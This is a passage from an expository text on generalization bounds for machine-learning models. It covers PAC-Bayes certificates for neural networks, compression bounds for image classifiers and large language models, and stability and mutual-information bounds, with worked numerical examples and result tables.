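Suppose n = 60,000, δ = 0.01, the divergence is 5,000 nats, and the Gibbs predictor mislabels 3% of the training examples. The term ln(2√n/δ) is 10.8, so the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound is 5,010.8/60,000, or 0.0835. McAllester's form adds √(0.0835/2) = 0.204 to the training error and gives a bound of 23.4%. Solving kl(0.03‖q) = 0.0835 for q gives a Langford–Seeger bound of 15.4%.

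The difference between the two forms is greatest when the training error is near zero. With no training errors, McAllester's bound would be 20.4% and the tighter bound 8.0%. The divergence accounts for almost all of the complexity term, so δ has little effect. If the divergence were 50,000 nats and the training error still 3%, the tighter bound would be 63%, which is below 100% but worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

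### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

A network with half a million weights might seem certain to have an enormous divergence, but the number of weights does not determine it. If a weight has mean w₀ and variance λ under the prior and mean w and variance s under the posterior, it contributes

½ ( s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ )

nats. A weight whose distribution stays the same contributes nothing. One whose mean stays the same but whose standard deviation shrinks to a tenth contributes about 1.8 nats. The divergence is small if the network still works when most of its weights are blurred by noise, and the sharpness measures in the previous section describe the same property.

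Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, looked for such distributions around trained networks. Langford and Rich Caruana had tried this in 2001 on networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centered the prior on the random initial weights, which is legitimate because those weights do not depend on the data. Then they placed a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights and adjusted all its means and variances by gradient descent to lower a version of McAllester's bound.

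The best prior variance depends on the data, so they fixed an infinite list of possible values in advance and used a union bound over them. Choosing the thousandth value on the list adds only about 14 nats. The training error of the Gibbs predictor cannot be computed exactly, so they estimated it from 150,000 draws of the weights and allowed for the estimation error. The final bounds use the Langford–Seeger form and hold with probability 0.965.

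| Hidden layers | Weights | KL (nats) | Bound | Test error, Gibbs predictor | Test error, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Three of 600 units | 1.19 million | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2.38 million | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

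In the smallest network, the divergence averages about 0.011 nats per weight. The bound is non-vacuous for true labels and vacuous for random ones on practically the same architecture, so it can distinguish the two cases, as any explanation of generalization must in light of the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It grows slowly with network size, from 16.1% to 22.3% as the number of weights increases fivefold.

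The bounds are still five to six times the actual test error, even on an easy two-class problem. Dziugaite and Roy report that a bound computed from held-out images would be about 3%. They say their result shows that the networks generalize to some extent, but that they cannot fully explain how well the networks do.

### Priors trained on part of the data

A prior centered on random weights favors networks that classify digits no better than chance, so any useful posterior must move away from it. The theorem allows a better prior, trained on one part of the data, if the bound is evaluated on the rest. The posterior can use all the data, because the theorem puts no restriction on it. In the bound, n is then the number of examples not used to train the prior, and R̂(Q) is the error on those examples.

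Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined this idea with a training objective that is tighter when errors are rare, and they call the resulting numbers risk certificates. The table shows their results for that objective on all ten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Each certificate holds with probability 0.965.

| Data and network | Data used to train the prior | Certificate | Test error, Gibbs predictor |
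|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 31.55% | 9.21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.79% | 2.02% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 21.65% | 5.13% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 21.74% | 16.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 18.06% | 14.63% |

On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 13 million weights, an objective based on McAllester's form of the bound did slightly better, giving a certified error bound of 16.67% and a test error of 14.75%.

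Training the prior also removed a conflict between accuracy and certification. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network had a test error of 0.92%, while the one trained to minimize the bound with a random prior had 5.13%, because the divergence term kept its weights close to their random starting values. Reducing that term's influence during training lowered the error to 3.05% but raised the certificate to 28.24%. With a trained prior, the certified network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one.

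The best share of the training data to use for the prior depends on the size of the dataset. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues varied this share on six datasets. On MNIST, the certificate of a small network fell from 32.1% with no data for the prior to 8.2% with a tenth and 3.0% with half. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, the certificate was lowest with half, at 12.7%, and rose to 18.2% with nine-tenths, because only about 370 emails were left to evaluate the bound.

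### The improvements of October 2025

Since the Langford–Seeger bound has no closed-form solution for R(Q), researchers usually train networks on a simpler formula that lies above it. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved tighter formulas of this kind. If K stands for the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger bound, one of them is

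R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + K + √(2 R̂(Q) K)

In the worked example, this gives 18.4%, compared with 22.3% for the closed-form bound behind the training objective in the table above. The exact solution is tighter, at 15.4%, and one can compute it after training, so the new formulas help mainly by leading training to better posteriors. García-Pérez and colleagues also derived the gradient of the exact solution, so one can train on the bound itself.

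Their experiments used only priors fixed without data. On MNIST, with a fully connected network, the new formula lowered the certificate from 42.5% to 33.5% under the same training procedure. After further adjustments, including a tuned weight on the divergence term, all the objectives reached 31.5%. This is almost the same as the 31.55% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained for the same kind of network, so the work improved the method more than the best available certificate. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing has a 90% error rate, the best certificate was 73.8%, for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but given the 2020 results, this can only be true for priors fixed without data. For larger networks the bound was vacuous, and training left the posterior at the prior.

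Some of the remaining looseness comes from measuring the divergence between distributions over weights when only the predictions matter. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing those leaving it by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. Rouchouse and colleagues show that such rescaling can make the divergence arbitrarily large for networks that compute the same function. They developed an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest divergence. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it typically reduced the divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues, however, argue that the divergence grows with the number of weights even when the network's behavior depends on far fewer dimensions, and they think PAC-Bayes in its current state is very unlikely to explain why deep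 learning works.

### Does the certificate cover the deployed network?

Engineers normally deploy a network with fixed weights, but these certificates apply to one that redraws its weights for every input. R(Q) is an average over these draws, so even with a certificate of 15.4%, a minority of the networks can be very poor, and the network at the center of Q could be one of them. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged this and left the error of the central network as an open problem. In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the central network had a lower error than the Gibbs predictor on MNIST with a random prior (2.57% against 5.13%) and about the same error on CIFAR-10. The certificate does not imply these results, which were measured on test data.

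One can deploy either the Gibbs predictor or a Q-weighted majority vote. When the vote is wrong on an input, models with at least half the weight under Q are wrong too, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R(Q). A 15.4% bound on R(Q) therefore gives a 30.8% bound for the vote, although voting usually reduces errors in practice.

Derandomized bounds, also called disintegrated bounds, apply to a single model drawn from Q. García-Pérez and colleagues cite work on them by Catoni, by Blanchard and Fleuret, and by Viallard and colleagues. In one version, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw, the model h satisfies

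kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The proof resembles the earlier one, except that it weights each model by P(h)/Q(h) to turn an average over Q into an average over P. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q, so a typical draw from Q gives a similar bound. In the worked example, a model with a log ratio of 5,000 and a training error of 3% would again have a bound of 15.4%, and the engineer could then keep its weights fixed.

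This answers the objection for a network that the engineer drew at random. It doesn't cover the central network, which was not drawn that way. An engineer who draws a hundred networks and keeps the best must also divide δ by a hundred. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to bound the error of trained networks as they are.

### Is a trained prior a held-out test in disguise?

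Trained priors give the tightest certificates, but García-Pérez and colleagues left them out of their study because, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, they consider the method equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero, and the theorem becomes a slightly weaker version of the ordinary bound for a model tested on held-out data.

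The published figures largely support them. For the CIFAR-10 certificate of 16.67%, the divergence was only 0.0003 nats per example. The network at the center of the prior already had a test error of 14.90%, and further training on all the data brought the Gibbs predictor to 14.75%. Larger improvements were possible but loosened the certificate. With a nine-layer network and half of the data used for the prior, the network at the center of the prior had a test error of 25.18%. One objective reduced the error to 23.07% but gave a certificate of 37.30%. Another stayed closer to the prior and gave an error of 25.37% and a certificate of 29.01%.

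A held-out test covers only the model that was tested. If the engineer then retrains it on all the data, the test result doesn't apply to the new model. A PAC-Bayes certificate can cover a model trained on all the data, though it loosens as the divergence between posterior and prior grows. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) use the term self-certified learning for methods that train on all available data and also produce a tight certificate. They compared this approach with ordinary training and held-out tests on four datasets, removing up to 98% of the examples, which left about 75 in the smallest. With so little data, setting some aside for testing made the ordinary networks less accurate, while the self-certified networks avoided that loss and had competitive certificates.

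The criticism therefore applies more to PAC-Bayes as an explanation of generalization than to its use for assurance. A certificate with a trained prior is as valid as one with a random prior, but most of the evidence for it comes from examples not used to train the prior. If the prior is fixed before any data, the bound has to account for everything the network learned, and the best error bounds in these studies are about 16% for sorting digits into two groups, 22% for identifying all ten digits and 74% for CIFAR-10. Compression bounds extend the method to much larger networks by using a prior that favors models with short descriptions.

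## Compression bounds, from image classifiers to language models

A compression bound measures a model's complexity by the number of bits needed to write the model down. Unlike most PAC-Bayes certificates, it covers a single model with fixed weights. Compression bounds were also the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the analyst, before seeing the data, chooses a code that assigns a string of bits to every model it can describe. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no model's string is the beginning of another's, so a reader always knows where a string ends. If k(h) is the length of model h's string, then the sum of 2^−k(h) over all models is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the weights P(h) = 2^−k(h) can serve as a prior.

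The proof is a union bound with unequal shares. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a fixed model's risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than t to exp(−2nt²). For each model, choose t so that this equals δ · 2^−k(h). The probabilities of failure then add up to at most δ, and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

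R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (k(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

When the description is long, δ has little effect, and the gap is at most about √(k ln 2 / 2n). If the loss has a range of Δ instead of 1, the square root is multiplied by Δ. This is called an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

With 50,000 images, the bound on the gap is 24 percentage points for a model that takes 1,000 bytes. A model must fit in about 350 bits for the bound to fall to 5 points. The pedestrian detector's ten million weights take 320 million bits in the usual 32-bit format, which gives a bound of 47, or 4,700 points. Large networks therefore need extreme compression for the bound to be useful.

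The bound also passes the random-label test. If a network reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories, anyone who has the images can recover the labels by running the network on them. For nearly all labelings, the network's description must therefore take about 166,000 bits or more, so the bound on the gap exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. True labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

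### The Solomonoff prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer to the question of which code the analyst should choose. His prior gives a model h a weight of about 2^−K(h), where K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs h in some fixed programming language. The prior therefore favors any model with a regularity that makes a shorter program possible.

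No algorithm can compute K(h) in general, but the bound needs only an upper limit on it. Any program that outputs h is at least as long as the shortest one. If a compression method stores the model in C bits, then

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C

where the last term pays for stating the length of the string. A poor compression method makes the bound looser but not false. The analyst can even try several methods on the trained model and keep the best, because the prior already covers all of them. The language and the decompression program must not depend on the data, however. A language with a one-bit command for "output this trained network" would make the description short and the bound worthless.

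### Compressed image classifiers

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes how compression bounds developed for image classifiers. Arora and colleagues (2018) related a network's description length to how well its layers tolerate perturbations. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the code length directly, reduced it by removing weights or storing them less precisely, and extended such bounds to ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) adopted the Solomonoff prior and changed the training itself, keeping the weights in the form θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short vector. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so only w needs storing. All three bounds limit the classification error of the compressed network.

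Bazinet and colleagues recently applied the bound with a very short w. They trained a standard 18-layer network on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned it on other images through a compressed update of about 0.03 kilobytes. The bound on its error was 20.15%, and its test error was 14.95%. But the bound was lowest for updates so small that fine-tuning barely improved the network, if at all. As with trained PAC-Bayes priors, most of the evidence came from images that the first stage had not used.

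### The first bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. GPT-2, an early family of models from OpenAI, has about 50,000 possible tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and a bound above this is vacuous.

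The tokens of a document depend on each other, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats whole documents as the independent examples. The loss is also unbounded, since a model may give the actual token a probability close to zero. The paper bounds it by prediction smoothing, which replaces the model's probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the number of possible tokens. With α = 0.1, the loss on any token can't exceed about 19 bits, and smoothing raises it by at most 0.15 bits.

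To compress the network, they combined the short vector w with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which expresses the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. In their method, SubLoRA, a fixed random projection maps w to the entries of the thin matrices. They used SubLoRA to train the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch.

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) | Best bound on top-1 error |
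|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Short vector only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong. The SubLoRA bound guarantees that this guess is right at least 3.6% of the time, which is far better than random guessing but of little practical use. The certified model often wrote ungrammatical text, while the ordinary model wrote reasonable sentences but had a vacuous bound.

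Lotfi and colleagues also certified models with up to 849 million weights and concluded that larger models generalize better. The evidence for this is thin, because the bounds measured in bits all lay between 11.95 and 12.12, and the bounds on classification error were tighter for smaller models. The evidence that the bounds depend on structure in the text is more convincing, because shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made the bounds worse and the top-1 bound vacuous.

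### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound using a dataset's tokens, which far outnumber its documents, as the data points. At each position in the text, the loss on the actual token is subtracted from the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. This difference is zero on average whatever the preceding text, so the running sum of the differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality bounds how far a martingale is likely to move from its starting value, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for sums of independent terms. The Occam bound then holds with n equal to the number of tokens.

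Researchers evaluated publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that store each weight in about 2 bits on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. With this many tokens, mild compression is enough to give a meaningful bound.

| Quantity bounded | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits per token) | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
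| Top-1 error | 47.50% | 47.85% | 58.26% | 99.99% |
| Top-100 error | 12.56% | 14.44% | 25.04% | 99.68% |

Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits. The term for the model's size is then √(14 × 10⁹ · ln 2 / (2.4 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.064, or about 6 of the 47.5 percentage points. For 70 billion weights the same term is about 20 points, so the largest model has the worst bound even though it fits the text best.

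Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict from counts of short token sequences, to find out how much knowledge of language such bounds certify. On the type of data used to train GPT-2, a chain that used only the previous token had a bound of 10.5 bits. The SubLoRA model's token-level bound was 10.49 bits, so it guaranteed no more than the bound for this very simple predictor. An ordinary GPT-2 model, compressed after training, had a bound of 7.6 bits. Longer chains had worse bounds than short ones because their tables of counts take too many bits to store.

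The token-level bound covers a narrower quantity than the usual risk. It limits the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after texts already in the dataset. It doesn't cover new texts, and chatbots constantly receive prompts that aren't in the dataset. If a text allows only one continuation, redrawing produces the same token and tests nothing, though Lotfi and colleagues reply that most texts allow many. They also estimated this expected loss for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, but a few models from one family are weak evidence for this link.

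Antibody design is a better match because biologists often start from a known antibody and use a model to choose which amino acid to substitute at some position. The starting sequences can therefore be the ones in the dataset. For a model with 94 million weights, the bound on top-1 error was 19.40%, compared with 96.56% for guessing.

### Larger models and more data

Developers usually increase the amount of data along with the size of the model. For a fixed amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from about 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio known as compute-optimal. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. At this ratio and a fixed number of bits per weight, C is the same for small and large models.

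Azuma's inequality bounds the gap at about Δ√(C/2), where Δ is the range of the loss. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used an inequality by David Freedman to prove a bound of the form ΔC + Σ√C, where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the value that the model's own probabilities imply. The new bound is tighter because C is well below 1 and Σ is much smaller than Δ.

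In the worked example, a model has 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so C is about 1/9. The description adds 1.2 nats per token to the training loss, smoothing adds 0.47, rounding the weights adds 0.1 and the variation in the loss adds 0.03, totaling 1.8. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

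They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, using 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not compress properly. The bound improved with scale only because the training loss and the smaller terms fell, while the description and smoothing terms stayed constant.

Finzi and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that larger models contain less information per weight. Their method uses a sender and a receiver who train identical copies of a model. The sender encodes each token using the current copy, and both then train on that token. The messages give the receiver both the data and the trained model, and their total length equals the total loss during training. Subtracting the length of the data when encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate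 grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The estimate is larger than the 4-bit description at the sizes they tested, and they expect it to become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion weights. It is also not a strict upper limit, because the final model may not be the most efficient way to encode the data. The theorem covers the smoothed and rounded model and, like the earlier token-level bound, only texts already in the dataset.

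### Bounds on solving tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded the model's accuracy on new tasks from the same distribution. Accuracy is closer to what a user cares about than next-token loss.

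A language model's answers are partly random, so it can succeed on a prompt once and fail the next time. Zhu and colleagues generated each answer by adding random noise to the tokens' scores and picking the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the model and the noise, so the Occam argument applies with each prompt and its noise treated as a single example.

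The teacher and student both started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Because this model was fixed in advance, only the update to it counts toward the description. The teacher was trained first, with ordinary LoRA. The student, which had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, then learned to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers, and those numbers were rounded to five possible values. On average, the student's update was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

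| Domain | Training tasks | Description of the update (bits) | Allowance in the bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column follows from their formula with δ = 0.05, 4,096 sampled tasks and 64 answers per task. It agrees with their report that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. Part of this gain may come from learning the required answer format, because the checker marks correct answers in the wrong format as failures. The same method could certify a model that judges whether a text is safe, given a reliable record of the right verdicts.

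The proof requires the base model to be independent of the training tasks. Many of the mathematics problems come from public collections, and if the base model had already seen them, the guarantee would not strictly hold. Zhu and colleagues also note that the bound assumes the tasks the model faces in use come from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown that such strong compression works for much larger models without loss of accuracy.

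They also prove that testing the student on fresh labeled tasks gives a bound that doesn't depend on the description length. With 4,096 such tasks and the same δ, the allowance would be about 2.4 points, even for the uncompressed teacher. The compression bound is useful mainly when training requires every labeled task.

### Certifying the original network

A compression bound certifies the compressed network, but an engineer may want to deploy the original. This is less of a problem for the 2-bit LLaMA2 models, which are usable themselves. It is a serious problem for SubLoRA, where the certified model is much worse than an ordinary one.

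Bazinet and colleagues address it with a surrogate, a second model h that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network f mislabels an input, either h mislabels it too or the two models disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree)

Measuring disagreement requires only unlabeled inputs that were not used in training. The share of these inputs on which the models disagree, plus a margin for sampling error, bounds the last term. The method places no restriction on f's architecture or training.

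| Way of certifying the surrogate | Bound for f, MNIST | Bound for f, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Measured test error of f | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A norm-based bound on the same CIFAR-10 network's error was about 10²¹ percent. The researchers also tried sample compression, which describes a model by the few training examples that determine it. Engineers use this method for learned controllers. But the tightest result came from a surrogate certified by an ordinary held-out test.

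The inequality bounds f's error by the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, so the bound is loose when f is much more accurate than its surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and f had 5.84%, so they must disagree on at least 9.1% of the test images. Even if both terms were known exactly, the bound could not fall below 24%. A good surrogate for a very capable model may be hard to find, and the method does not yet cover text generation.

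Compression bounds work better for comparing two versions of one model. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the increase in error from storing each weight in 4 bits at about 2 percentage points. Neither version of either model had a non-vacuous bound on its own error.

### Does a tight bound explain generalization?

In their 2022 image-classification study, Lotfi and colleagues claimed that their compression bounds were tight enough to explain why networks generalize. Zhang and Louis dispute this. They report that both components of this bound, the tightest available, fail their tests of whether a measure behaves as the network's performance does. They also repeat Arora and colleagues' worry that optimizing a bound for tightness can sacrifice insight.

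The language-model results give a separate reason for caution, because the LLaMA2 bounds get worse from 7 to 70 billion weights while the fit to the text improves. An engineer who chose among these models by their bounds would pick the one that predicts text least well. A description length is only an upper limit on a model's complexity, and it depends on how well someone compressed the model as well as on the model. Better compression might reverse the ranking, but nobody can compute the shortest description to find out.

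Zhang and Louis recommend an alternative bound based on the functions that a network computes. It replaces the description length with −log₂ p, where p is the probability that randomly chosen weights fit all the training labels. In their experiments this bound was non-vacuous, ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, and followed the decline in error as the sample grew. It depends on the architecture and the data but not on the training method, so it can't show how training affects generalization. In PAC-Bayes terms, it covers a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data. A compression bound depends on the code, but it covers a specific network that an engineer can deploy.

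## Bounds from algorithmic stability and information

VC, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds each include a term that depends on which models the algorithm could have returned. Another approach is to measure how much the returned model depends on any single training example. If replacing one training image hardly changes the pedestrian detector's behavior, the detector can't have fitted that image much better than an image it has never seen.

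Rogers and Wagner applied this idea in 1978 to nearest-neighbor rules, which label an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. These rules have infinite VC dimension, so VC theory gives no guarantee for them. But removing one of the n training examples affects only the votes near it, and changes the label of a fresh input with probability at most k/n. With five neighbors and 50,000 examples, this probability is at most one in 10,000.

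### Uniform stability

Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns for the sample S, and ℓ(h, z) the loss of model h on example z. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if

| ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z) | ≤ γ

for every example z and every two samples S and S′ of size n that differ in one example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced this condition. They removed an example instead of replacing one, and a limit of β on the effect of removal implies γ ≤ 2β.

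The expected generalization gap is at most γ. Let S be a random sample, z′ one more example drawn independently, and S′ the sample S with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by z′. Since z′ is independent of S, the expected risk is the average of ℓ(A(S), z′). The expected loss on the i-th training example is the average of ℓ(A(S), zᵢ), which equals the average of ℓ(A(S′), z′) because zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution and can be swapped. S and S′ differ in only one example, so by stability the two averages differ by at most γ. This holds for every i, and therefore for the average over the training sample, regardless of the hypothesis class.

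An engineer has only one sample, however, and an expected gap of one point is compatible with a gap of 100 points on one sample in a hundred. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing an example changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent examples, then gives the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. With probability at least 1 − δ,

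R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + γ + (2nγ + 1) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 50,000 images, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1/n, the allowance is 2 percentage points. With γ = 1/√n, or about 0.0045, it is 305 points, although the expected gap is below half a point. More data would not help, because for γ = 1/√n the allowance stays above 300 points at every sample size. This case matters because some standard methods for convex problems reach their lowest expected loss at about this level of stability, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*.

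Feldman and Vondrák reduced the allowance to

c · ( γ ln n · ln(n/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

for some constant c. With γ = 1/√n it now shrinks almost as fast as the sampling error of a model fixed in advance. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof and improved the first term to γ ln n · ln(1/δ). But the constants matter for a certificate. Following them through the shorter proof gives an allowance of about 37 for 50,000 images, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1/√n, and it takes more than 200 million images to bring it below 1.

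Uniform stability also doesn't suit the 0–1 loss. If replacing one example ever changes the label of one input, a deterministic algorithm has γ = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore used a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the score for the correct label rises. They applied it to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights w. For inputs of length at most 1, the error rate is at most the smoothed training loss plus

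1/(λn) + (1 + 2/λ) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this allowance is 2 points for λ = 1, 14 points for λ = 0.1 and 137 points for λ = 0.01. A strong penalty makes the classifier stable but keeps the scores close to zero, which raises the training loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that their method is unsuited to algorithms that simply minimize the training error.

### Gradient descent

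Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is uniformly stable if training is short enough. They compared two runs on samples that differ in one example, with the same random choices in both. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, changes by at most L per unit of change in the weights, and is smooth enough for the step sizes αₜ. At most steps both runs use the same example, and convexity ensures that such a step does not move their weights further apart. With probability 1/n a step uses the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. Adding up the steps gives

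γ ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

where γ now limits the difference in loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. For L = 1, 50,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, the expected gap is at most 2 points after one pass through the data, 20 after ten passes and 100 after fifty. If the loss is strongly convex, as it is with a squared penalty on the weights, steps on a shared example pull the two runs together, and Hardt and colleagues obtain a limit that holds however long training lasts.

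For convex problems, this improves on uniform convergence. Feldman and Vondrák note that on several standard problems in d dimensions, the best possible uniform convergence bound is worse by a factor on the order of √d.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which a step on a shared example can push the runs apart. If β limits how fast the gradient changes, each such step of size α can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αβ. With αβ = 0.01, a thousand steps could multiply it by about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by letting the step size decay. The runs are identical until they first use the example that differs, usually late in training, when the steps are small. The argument works only if the number of steps grows no faster than n^c, for some c slightly above 1. It does not cover long training with steps that stay large.

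Better analysis is unlikely to remove this difficulty. In the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a small Inception network had a 90-point gap, so its training procedure can't have a γ much below 0.9, even for true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that uniform stability may be too strong a condition for large non-convex models, and that much current theory uses weaker or data-dependent versions. Most of the weaker versions bound only the expectation or the variance of the gap.

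### Mutual information

Information-theoretic bounds average over samples instead of taking the worst pair. The mutual information I(W; S) between the sample S and the trained model W is the average KL divergence from the distribution of models for a given sample to the distribution of models averaged over all samples. In PAC-Bayes terms, the second distribution is the prior. If the trained model does not depend on the sample, I(W; S) is zero.

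Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the expected gap by this quantity. For a loss between 0 and 1,

| expected gap | ≤ √( I(W; S) / (2n) )

To derive the bound, we first pair a trained model with an independent sample. The difference between risk and empirical risk is then zero on average, and the average of exp(λ · difference) is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for every λ. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, replacing the independent sample with the model's own training sample adds the term I(W; S), so λ · (expected gap) ≤ I(W; S) + λ²/(8n). Setting λ = √(8n · I(W; S)) gives the bound, and the same argument covers negative gaps.

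If the detector contains 1,000 nats of information about its 50,000 training images, the expected gap is at most √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1. This is only 0.02 nats of information per image, and lowering the bound to 0.05 would require reducing the total to 250 nats. Like the proof of stability in expectation, the result describes an average over samples and has no confidence parameter.

An engineer can't compute I(W; S) from one training run, because it depends on the unknown distribution D and on what the algorithm would return for every other sample. An upper limit on I(W; S) has to come from knowledge of the algorithm. One such limit is the length of the stored model, since a file of k bits can't contain more than k bits of information. For the uncompressed detector, this limit gives the same useless figure as the compression bound.

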